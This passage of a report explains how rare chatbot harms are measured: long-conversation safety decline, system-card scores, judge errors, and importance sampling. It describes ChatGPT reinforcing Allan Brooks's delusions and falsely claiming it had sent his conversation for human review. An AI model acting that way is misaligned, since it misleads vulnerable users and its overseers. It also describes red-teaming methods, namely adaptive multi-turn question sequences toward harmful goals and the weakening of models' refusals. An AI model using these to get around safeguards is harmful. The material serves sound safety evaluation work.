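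GPT-4o labeled the conversations, and two physicians who checked 400 of them agreed with 94.3% of its labels. GPT-4o was slightly lenient, finding a collapse rate of 54.7% in that sample, compared with the physicians' 60.1%. The main limitation is that every user was seriously ill and openly determined to avoid a doctor. The percentages measure how well a safe first reply holds up in that situation, but not how often the situation arises.

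### Newer models in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the areas where the company needed stronger safeguards. That October, OpenAI reported that its latest models had kept "over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations, based on real situations it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The test covered requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm.

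*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026, *JMIR Mental Health*) describes the evaluation as 40 turns long. The August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable replies as earlier messages accumulated, while the October version remained more stable. This is evidence that the decline seen in other models is not inevitable.

The 95% figure still leaves the risk over a whole conversation very uncertain. Suppose it is a share of replies, and 5% of replies fall short at every turn. Then 87% of 40-turn conversations would contain at least one failure if failures were independent, but only 5% would if the failures all fell in the same conversations. The TAF-MED results suggest that failures do cluster in certain conversations, but not completely.

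OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, now include tests in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation and adapts to the replies. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
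| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

The scores for mental health and self-harm are well above those of GPT-5.1, but the self-harm score fell by about six points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers GPT-5.5 largely comparable to GPT-5.3 and found that the drop in the emotional reliance score was not statistically significant. The card doesn't give the length of the conversations or a score for each turn, so readers can't tell whether the failures came early or late.

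OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. Astra also better resisted simulated attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. These results support the view that newer models cope better with long, difficult conversations. But the tests again use deliberately difficult cases, so they don't measure the hazard an ordinary user faces at turn 10 or turn 1,000.

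### Why length could matter

One likely cause is the chatbot's own earlier replies, which are part of the text the model continues. Once it has given partial help, more help fits the conversation better than a sudden refusal would. In TAF-MED, 93 of the 224 first failures at turn 3 followed a second reply that disclosed some relevant information but gave no usable advice. But of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply, 495 returned to a safe one at turn 3. To isolate the effect of earlier replies, researchers could give every model the same safe first reply, as Jamil and Schmitt suggest, and compare the results with those after a partial concession.

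A chatbot can also lose track of something important that the user mentioned much earlier. Shen and colleagues tested this with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to ask before deleting any email, discusses other things at length, and then asks it to continue tidying the inbox. GPT-5.5 completed such tasks but broke the earlier rule in 12.4% of runs. The figure was 1.0% both when the user repeated the rule after an equally long conversation and when the conversation was short and the rule was not repeated. A long conversation therefore did harm only when the model had to recall the rule from far back.

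OpenAI reported a similar weakness in July 2026. Its models remembered instructions less well on long tasks, and training them to remember helped them behave as intended for longer. A chatbot with this weakness could forget an early mention of suicidal thoughts that would change the meaning of a later question, though neither result concerns conversations of that kind.

The user changes during a conversation too. If a chatbot agrees with a mistaken belief, the user may become more certain of it, and their more certain messages may draw stronger agreement. Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT are a well-documented example. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self proved he could not die. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler,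 a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words.

Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so automated checks could pick up signs of trouble in this case. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT said it had sent the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way of doing so.

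Brooks's is a single case, chosen because it went badly, so it can't show how the hazard changes as a conversation gets longer. Survival analysis would also leave out most of what happened to Brooks because, like per-user risk, it stops at the first harmful reply.

If a chatbot remembers earlier sessions, any of these effects could carry over into a new conversation. The earlier calculation assumed that the hazard resets with each new conversation, so it would then understate the risk to people who keep their conversations short. Morrin is concerned about chatbots that recall something from an earlier session, endorse it and then build on it.

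Memory can also make a chatbot safer. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious concern arises. In tests spread over several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the baseline rates, so these gains can't be converted into hazards. The results suggest that the effect of memory depends on what the system stores and how it uses it, so a test with memory switched off could overestimate or underestimate the risk.

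### Harm without a harmful reply

Everything so far depends on identifying individual replies as harmful. Morrin, who studies psychosis at King's College London, argues that people can deteriorate even if no reply is openly unsafe. They may use the chatbot compulsively, lose sleep, withdraw from other people, or give it more and more of their attention. In this account, the harm builds up over days or weeks through many exchanges that each look acceptable.

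Counting harmful replies can seriously understate the risk from many mildly harmful ones. Suppose a judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 and counts those that score at least 0.75. If a user receives 500 replies that mildly encourage a delusion and score 0.5 each, the count is zero. Lowering the threshold would catch these replies, but also many harmless replies to people who were merely enthusiastic about an idea.

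A better remedy is to change the event to the turn by which the chatbot has clearly helped a false belief to grow, which a judge could mark after reading a long stretch of conversation. Analysts could then compute hazards and survival curves for that event as they do for a harmful reply. Morrin similarly proposes measuring how many turns usually pass before the first high-risk sign and whether a change to the chatbot delays it. Some tests already follow conversations this way. Psychosis-bench, for example, uses 12-turn scenarios to track how far a model confirms a delusion, how far it enables harm, and how often it offers help. Real-life spirals can run to hundreds of exchanges, so Morrin wants researchers to check short tests against much longer conversations.

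Some harms don't show up in a transcript. Two people can write nearly the same messages while one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, and a user may never mention losing a night's sleep. Morrin therefore recommends asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue. With consent, researchers could also link donated transcripts to hospital admissions and other health records.

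The article is an argument supported by reported cases and earlier studies, and it doesn't estimate how much of the harm from chatbots builds up in this way. If the share is large, a low per-user risk would show only that few people receive an openly harmful reply, and some of the people counted as unharmed would be unwell. Morrin would still keep the existing checks for acute dangers, where a single reply can do serious harm.

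## How much direct testing does a rare harm require?

Direct testing means sampling turns or whole conversations, labelling the replies and counting the harmful ones. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs less than once in N turns, a tester needs about 3 × N turns with no harmful replies. For the rates in the six-month example, that means hundreds of thousands or millions of turns. The judge that labels them can easily flag more harmless replies by mistake than there are harmful replies in the sample.

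### The rule of three

If the per-turn rate is p, a test of n independent turns comes out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean test therefore never shows that p is zero. It only rules out values of p so high that a clean result would have been unlikely, and statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

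upper 95% bound on p ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n turns finds no harmful replies, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful replies is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand clean turns put the bound at 0.3%, which is far too high to be useful for estimating six-month risk. The same arithmetic gives the test's detection floor, the lowest rate it can reliably detect. If the true rate is 3/n, the test has a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful reply.

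The rule works for users as well as turns. The last two rows below use histories of 5,400 turns.

| Claim | Clean sample needed |
|---|---|
| Per-turn rate below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 turns |
| Per-turn rate below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million turns |
| Six-month per-user risk below 1% | 300 user histories (1.62 million turns) |
| Six-month per-user risk below 0.1% | 3,000 user histories (16.2 million turns) |

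Reading 16.2 million turns at one minute each would take a person 270,000 hours. Generating them before a model's release also takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls plain sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, and the methods in the next section are meant to reduce the number of samples. After release, the shortage is of reliable labels, not turns. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week in 2025, so 16.2 million is less than a thousandth of one week's traffic.

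A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. If the true per-user risk is 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, the chance that 3,000 histories contain no harmful reply is only 22%, so the chatbot would usually fail despite meeting the standard. A test that allows up to ten affected users needs about 17,000 histories, or 92 million turns, to support the same claim, but this chatbot would pass it about three times in four.

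Testers who find some harmful replies can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, which is based on the exact binomial distribution. If a test finds x harmful replies in n turns, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the harm rate at which a test of that size would find x or fewer 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which it would find x or more 2.5% of the time. A common shortcut, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare harms because it gives an interval from 0 to 0 when the test finds none.

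The Clopper-Pearson interval splits its 5% chance of error between the two sides, so its upper limit after a test with no harmful replies is about 3.7/n. A tester who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the limit to about 3/n, the rule of three. This one-sided limit rises to 4.7/n after one harmful reply and 17/n after ten.

### Counting users instead of turns

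The rule of three requires independent observations, and turns from one user are not independent because they share a person, a set of topics and often a conversation. If only 1% of users are at risk, a test of 100 user histories has a 37% chance of including none of them, however many turns each history contains.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r,

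where m is now the number of turns per user and r is the correlation between two turns from the same user. For a rare harm, r is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen turn is harmful, given that another turn from the same user is. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the estimated rate.

In the earlier illustration, where about 1% of users account for 80% of the harmful replies, r is 0.001. With 5,400 turns per user, the design effect is 1 + 5,399 × 0.001, or 6.4. If 1 in 100,000 replies is harmful, a test of 3,000 such users would find about 162 harmful replies. The 95% margin of error would be about 25 replies either way if the turns were independent, but clustering raises it to about 63. The 16.2 million turns therefore estimate the rate only as precisely as 2.5 million independent turns would. Adding more turns from the same users helps less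 and less, because one user's turns can never provide more information than 1/r independent turns, in this case 1,000.

The design effect describes the spread of an estimate, so it is only a rough guide when a test finds no harmful replies. Counting user histories avoids this problem. Each history either contains a harmful reply or does not, and if the tester picks users at random, their results are independent of one another. The rule of three then applies directly to per-user risk, even if the turns within a history depend strongly on one another and the hazard changes over time.

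This protection requires no extra turns. If every turn carried the same independent risk, a per-user risk of 0.1% would mean a per-turn rate of about 1 in 5.4 million, and the rule of three would again require 16.2 million turns. Counting histories instead of turns lets a tester estimate the per-user risk without assuming that every turn carries an equal and independent risk. However, a six-month history takes six months to collect.

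When a test does find harmful replies, analysts can still estimate the per-turn rate if they treat each user's turns as a block. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of scientific papers, uses this technique on pairs of review comments from 82 papers. Because comments on the same paper resemble each other, the analysts drew 82 whole papers at random, allowing repeats, and did this 10,000 times. They took the middle 95% of the resulting estimates as their interval. For a chatbot, the analyst would draw whole users instead of papers.

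### Certificates for five-turn conversations

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) applies Clopper-Pearson intervals to conversations instead of single replies. Its framework, C3LLM, starts from a harmful goal, such as learning how to make a dangerous substance. For each of 68 goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, language models wrote questions that approach the goal indirectly, and the researchers kept 100. They then linked questions that were similar in meaning but not near-duplicates.

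A conversation is a sequence of five questions, drawn at random under a stated rule. The first rule picks questions independently and sometimes adds a jailbreak. The second follows links between related questions, and the third is a variant of the second that ends on a question close to the harmful goal. The fourth adapts to the chatbot's replies, moving towards the goal after an answer and away after a refusal. For each goal and rule, the researchers drew 50 conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply gave away the harmful information.

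The table gives the median interval across goals when the last question was close to the goal.

| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 10.6% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5% to 24.3% | 30.9% to 59.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.5% to 45.7% | 43.2% to 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% to 50.8% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
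| Mistral Large | 43.2% to 71.8% | 53.3% to 80.5% |

Each interval covers the probability that a conversation drawn under that rule contains at least one reply the judge labels catastrophic. It also applies to conversations nobody tested. A hundred questions allow about nine billion sequences of five. Fifty random draws are enough to bound the rate across all of them, because the calculation depends on how the tester draws the sample, not on how many sequences exist.

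The bound holds only for the stated distribution. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median interval was 19.5% to 46.7% in the table, but 2.8% to 20.5% for the same goals when the questions were independent and sometimes carried a jailbreak. Neither way of choosing questions reflects what ordinary users ask, so neither interval measures per-user risk. To certify per-user risk, a tester would have to draw from real user histories or a convincing imitation of them.

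It also takes far fewer conversations to show that a model is dangerous than to show that it is safe. With 50 conversations, a lower limit of 54% on the failure rate is strong evidence against a model, but 50 conversations without a failure still leave an upper limit of 7.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a failure for every goal and rule. The intervals also assume that GPT-4o's labels are correct. Labeling errors matter little when a third of conversations fail, but they matter a great deal when only one in 100,000 turns fails.

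### When most flags are false

Suppose 1 in 100,000 replies is harmful, and a judge catches all of them but also flags 1 in 1,000 acceptable replies. In a million replies, it flags 10 harmful ones and about 1,000 acceptable ones. Only about 1% of its flags are correct, so counting flags overstates the rate of harmful replies about a hundredfold.

A judge's errors accumulate over a user's history just as harmful replies do. If false flags occur at random, a judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 acceptable replies would raise at least one false flag for 42% of users with 5,400 turns. The true per-user risk in this example is only 5.3%. In practice, false flags probably cluster on certain people, such as crime novelists, in which case the judge would wrongly flag fewer users but flag each of them more often.

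OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote to its October 2025 figures. To catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, the company has to accept some false positives. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania are just as rare, appearing in 0.01% of messages. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would report that same rate even if nobody showed any such signs.

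For rare harms, false positives distort the measured rate much more than misses do. Missing a tenth of the harmful replies lowers the measured rate by a tenth, whereas a false-positive rate equal to the true rate doubles it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this when it measures what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The company uses a language model to judge the content, and writes the model's instructions to keep false positives as low as possible while still catching a required share of violations.

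Human labels are imperfect too. When more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI assess replies about mental health in serious and difficult situations, pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases. Experts would presumably agree almost always about help with a spreadsheet, so their error rate across all turns must be far lower than one in four. But harmful replies tend to occur in difficult situations, so the number of harmful replies counted depends partly on which expert's opinion the tester accepts.

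### Correcting the judge's count

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct its count. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful replies it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable replies it flags. The share of all replies it flags is then

q = s × p + f × (1 − p),

and solving for the true rate gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. To use it, testers estimate s and f from a calibration set of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction in simulations that estimated the share of correct answers from 1,000 judged replies and 200 calibration labels. The true share varied from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. The corrected 95% intervals contained it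 about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw count almost never did, except at a few values of the true share.

The correction becomes unstable when the harm is much rarer than the judge's false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. It flags 1,009 replies per million, of which 1,000 are false alarms and only nine are harmful. If people check 100,000 acceptable replies to measure the false-positive rate, they should find about 100 false flags, but could easily find 90 or 110 by chance. Finding 90 would make the corrected rate twelve times too high, and finding 110 would make it negative.

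Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate shows where the trouble comes from. If the judge labels n replies, and the calibration set has a acceptable replies and b harmful ones, the variance is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/a + p² × s(1 − s)/b] / (s − f)².

Judging more replies shrinks only the first term. The middle term, which comes from uncertainty about false positives, stays almost the same however small p becomes. In this example, people would have to label about 50 million acceptable replies to bring the standard error down to half the true rate. They could reach the same precision by labelling 400,000 ordinary turns without the judge.

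Lee and colleagues derive a general condition under which a corrected judge beats the same number of human labels used alone. For rare harms, it reduces to roughly f < p × s × (2s − 1), where f is the judge's false-alarm rate, p is the rate at which the harm occurs, and s is the judge's sensitivity. If a harm occurs 10 times per million replies, a judge with 90% sensitivity would have to raise fewer than about 7 false alarms per million acceptable replies to help measure it.

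Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J (s − f) before trusting a corrected estimate, because the variance grows as 1/J². For rare harms, this check is necessary but far from sufficient. The correction fails in the example even though the judge has an excellent J of 0.899.

Fiedler also warns against calibrating a judge on one model's replies and reusing the result for another. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers from Google's Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. In Fiedler's simulations, correcting a comparison of two models made it worse when a mismatch of this kind was large enough. A developer who releases a new model therefore needs new calibration labels for it.

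### Using human labels well

The most effective remedy is to have people review every flag. If a judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per turn screens 3,000 histories of 5,400 turns each, it raises about 1,620 false flags. Reviewers can read those in a few days, but they could not read all 16.2 million turns. Once they discard the false flags, the judge's false-positive rate affects the result only where the reviewers make mistakes.

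Reviewers cannot recover harmful replies that the judge missed. If the judge would catch every affected user and reviewers confirm no harmful reply in 3,000 histories, the upper bound on per-user risk is 0.1%. The bound rises to 0.11% if the judge would catch 90% of affected users, and to 0.2% if it would catch only half. A modest shortfall in sensitivity therefore raises the bound only slightly, provided the tester knows how large the shortfall is.

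Measuring how many harmful turns the judge misses is difficult, because such turns are rare in a random sample of unflagged turns. If people read 10,000 unflagged turns and find nothing wrong, up to 3 in 10,000 could still be harmful, which is 30 times the true rate in the example. Testers can instead measure the judge's sensitivity on a collection of replies known to be harmful. This works only if those replies are as hard for the judge to recognise as the harmful replies in real use.

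A weighted sample makes better use of the labels. The tester gives every turn some chance of selection but favours turns that look risky, then weights each selected turn in inverse proportion to its chance, so a harmful reply with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts as 50. At Pinterest, this raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy, without biasing the estimate. The company labels most of the sample with a language model and sends a random part to people to measure the model's errors.

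Sampling risky items too heavily makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling items in proportion to their risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. A few violations with low scores then had very large weights in the estimate, so the result depended on whether the sample happened to include one.

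Such violations can also make a wrong estimate look precise. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods that let a model choose which items people should label. One dataset had 142,404 card payments, 223 of them fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the payments, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 63% to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for a simple random sample. The model had given 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%, so the methods seldom picked them. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without these cases produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. A safety judge that is confidently wrong about one kind of harmful reply would cause the same failure.

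Several newer methods combine a few human labels with many judge labels. Prediction-powered inference starts from the judge's average over all replies and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a random sample. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative, so a poor judge does little damage to the estimate, and Fiedler found it steadier than Rogan-Gladen when judges were weak. But if the judge's false alarms far outnumber the harmful replies, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels and needs nearly as many of them as it would without a judge.

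Other methods constrain the estimates of s and f. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts both to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This cut the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when replies were also grouped by the judge's confidence. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) needed 17% fewer human labels than the best rival method to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines, but 55% of those headlines were misinformation. Improvements of this size are useful for common failures but small compared with the hundredfold excess of false flags in the example.

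Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test to certify that a failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test widens the margin of safety to allow for uncertainty about the judge. Their simulations used a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. They note that the test's normal approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds in those cases.

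Most of these methods estimate the share of replies that are harmful, not the share of users affected. Dobi and colleagues call the share of users affected "user reach" and leave it to future work, suggesting that a platform could sample users first and then items within each user. For a chatbot, a sample of turns from each history would show roughly how many harmful replies a group of users received. But it could not show that any one history was free of them, so to measure user reach, the judge would still have to screen every turn of the sampled histories.

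## How does importance sampling estimate a harm too rare to observe?

Importance sampling draws replies from an altered version of the chatbot that gives harmful replies often, then corrects for the alteration by giving each harmful reply a small weight. A few hundred samples can measure a harm as precisely as a million direct samples would if the alteration is well chosen, but a poor choice can make the estimate a hundred times too low without any sign the tester can see. The method works on one fixed input at a time, so it estimates query risk.

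### Reweighting replies from a less safe model

Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives reply x to the input, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge labels x harmful and 0 if it does not. The query risk is

Q = the sum, over all replies x, of p(x) × h(x).

Now take a second model, the proposal model, which gives reply x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

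Q = the sum, over all replies x, of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

This is the average value of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x) among replies from the proposal model. A tester can therefore draw n replies from the proposal model and compute

estimate of Q = (1/n) × the sum, over the n replies, of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x).

The ratio p(x) / q(x) is the reply's weight. Each of the n terms has an average of Q, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average Q over many repetitions of the test. This holds only if the proposal model can produce every harmful reply that the real model can. If q(x) is zero for one of them, that reply is never sampled and the estimate is too low on average.

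To find a weight, the tester runs the finished reply through both models. Each model gives a probability for every token, and the probability of the reply is the product of these, so small differences between the models compound. If the real model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal model does, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

The ideal proposal model would give only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the real model gives them, so that q(x) = p(x) × h(x) / Q. Every weight would then equal Q, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this model directly, because the formula contains the unknown Q. A practical proposal model should approximate it by giving harmful replies often and raising the probability of each by about the same factor.

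Suppose that the query risk, Q, is 1 in 10,000 and the tester can draw n = 500 samples. The relative error of direct sampling is the square root of (1 − Q) / (n × Q), or 447%. About 95% of such tests would produce no harmful replies. Most of the others would produce exactly one, giving an estimated risk of 1 in 500, which is twenty times too high.

Suppose a proposal model gives harmful replies 20% of the time and each harmful reply has the same weight, 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. The 500 samples contain about 100 harmful replies, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The count could easily be 91 or 109 by chance, which gives a relative error of about 9%. Direct sampling would need 1.25 million replies to reach the same relative error.

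Real weights are never exactly equal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into a part due to the scarcity of harmful replies and a part due to uneven weights. In the notation used here,

relative error = the square root of (1 − r + v) / (n × r),

where r is the share of the proposal model's replies that are harmful, and v is the variance of the harmful replies' weights divided by the square of their mean. With v = 0 and r = 0.2, this is the 9% of the example. With v = 10, it rises to 33%.

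### Choosing the proposal model

Angell and colleagues start from a family of less safe models, which they make by adjusting the target model's internal activity while it writes. The adjustment weakens the model's tendency to refuse, and they can vary its strength. A strong adjustment makes harmful replies common, but it can also lead to wording that the target model would hardly ever use, which makes the weights uneven. Two further settings keep the less safe model close to the target model.

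One setting mixes the two models at every token. If the real model contributes a tenth of the mixture, no token can be more than ten times as likely under the real model as under the mixture. The mixture can then produce anything the real model can, as importance sampling requires. But the limit applies to each token separately, so a long reply can still have a very large weight.

The other setting is how much of the reply the less safe model writes before the real model takes over. A reply that opens like an answer tends to continue as one, so changing only the opening may be enough. After the switch, both probabilities in the ratio are equal, so the weight depends only on the opening tokens.

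To choose the strength, the mixture and the switching point, Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for rare events. They generate replies with randomly chosen settings and give each harmful one a weight w(x), its probability under the real model divided by its probability under this random assortment. They then give every candidate setting s the score

score of s = the average, over the replies, of w(x) × h(x) × log q_s(x),

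where q_s(x) is the probability of reply x under that setting. The setting with the highest score comes closest, within the family, to the ideal proposal model. The search is cheap because each candidate only has to score existing replies. Angell and colleagues ran it on a tenth of their requests and used the winning setting for all of them. On each of the five models they tested, it gave a smaller error than the other strengths they tried.

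They then reused the 313 openly harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment and drew 1,000 replies to each from the proposal model. Most of the estimates were close to those from 10,000 direct samples. They estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and report that 500 are enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

The benchmark limits what this comparison can establish. If 10 of 10,000 direct samples are harmful, the 95% interval for the true risk runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harm, so nothing confirms their lowest estimates, including the figure of about one in a million for Phi-4 in the rewording experiment. The high estimates are better supported. On a subset of 100 requests, each sampled directly 100 times, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply for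 5% of the original wordings and 31% of the worst rewordings.

The same method can estimate how often models fail on harmless questions. Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). For each trait they used 20 leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Another language model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a reply counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

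These questions resemble what ordinary people ask a chatbot more than requests for help with a crime do. But Angell and colleagues needed questions on which the models failed often enough to check the estimate by direct sampling. They acknowledge that a typical harmless message has a negligible chance of causing either failure.

### When a steady estimate is far too low

Suppose a chatbot can answer one input with dangerous advice in two ways. It gives the advice bluntly in 1 reply per million and in a warm, caring tone in 99 per million, so the query risk is again 1 in 10,000. The tester's proposal model gives the blunt version in 20% of replies but the caring version in only 100 per million, hardly more often than the chatbot does.

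A blunt reply then has a weight of 0.000005 and a caring one a weight of 0.99. A test of 500 samples has a 95% chance of including no caring reply. In that case, the tester sees about 100 harmful replies with identical weights, calculates a relative error of 9%, and estimates the risk at one in a million, which is a hundred times too low. Repeating the test will usually give the same answer. About one test in twenty does include a caring reply, and its estimate is then around 1 in 500, which is twenty times too high. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare overestimates balance the many underestimates.

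Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. The proposal model assigns too little probability to some of the harmful replies that the real model would give, so those replies seldom appear in the sample and have very large weights when they do.

A common check is the effective sample size, which for the harmful replies in a sample is

(sum of their weights)² / (sum of their squared weights).

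A hundred harmful replies with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them weighs a hundred times as much as each of the others, the effective sample size falls to 3.9, because that one reply accounts for about half of the estimate. A low value is therefore a good reason to distrust a result, but a high value is only weak evidence that the result is sound, since it would be 100 in the example of the two tones. Yang and colleagues point out that a tester can't use the observed weights to confirm that the proposal model covers the replies nobody has seen.

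Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that under fairly general conditions importance sampling needs roughly e^L samples. For a rare event, L is the average of log(q*(x) / q(x)) over the harmful replies that the real model gives, where q is the proposal model and q* is the ideal one. If 20% of the proposal model's replies are harmful and their weights are equal, e^L is 5. In the example of the two tones, a fifth of the replies are also harmful, but e^L is about 8,800, nearly as many as the 10,000 samples for direct sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the sample variance to decide whether an estimate has converged. A tester can't reliably estimate L from the sample either, because the sample is missing the replies that affect L most.

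The method of Angell and colleagues did poorly in an outside test. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples and averaged five runs. For requests about disinformation, the method estimated the risk at 1.8%, compared with 2.6% from 10,000 direct samples. It gave 2.1% for hate and harassment, compared with 3.8% from direct sampling, and 0.57% for illegal goods, compared with 0.25%. The effective sample sizes were about 6, 5 and 1, respectively.

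However, the proposal model in this test gave harmful replies only 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the time. In two of the three categories, that was less often than the real model, so the alteration had failed to make harmful replies more common. The average of five direct samples of the same size would typically have come within about 9%, 7% and 28% of the true value. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and the result may reflect a badly chosen proposal model more than a fault in the approach. Still, it shows that the approach can fail when others use it, although the low effective sample sizes gave a warning in this case.

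Under-coverage can also appear when the definition of harm changes. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a very small model writes a toxic children's story. With the original definition of toxic, Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate within about 3% of the reference value. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal model had concentrated on stories that met the original definition. A developer who broadens a safety policy therefore needs new samples, and probably a new proposal model.

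Mean squared relative error, the usual score for estimators, can hide the problem. A method that always returns zero scores 1, while direct sampling in the example of 500 replies scores 20 because its occasional overestimates are so large. A method that never detects anything would therefore appear twenty times better. Yang and colleagues found that, among a range of rare events in their own data, the one with the worst estimates, most of them far too low, showed the greatest improvement over direct sampling on this measure. They instead score methods by the number of factors of ten within which 95% of the estimates fall, and count an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

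### A trained proposal model and known answers

Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event. In each of 300 rounds, the copy writes 128 pieces of text and the program adjusts the copy's parameters. The adjustment rewards the copy for raising a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, and penalises it for moving away from the real model's token probabilities. If the effective sample size is too low, the program strengthens the penalty. After training, the program freezes the copy and draws fresh samples from it for the estimate.

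When the penalty was too weak, the copy settled on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates were far too low, but when it was too strong, the event remained rare. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, the training needs no examples of the event, which helps when the event is so rare that nobody has seen one.

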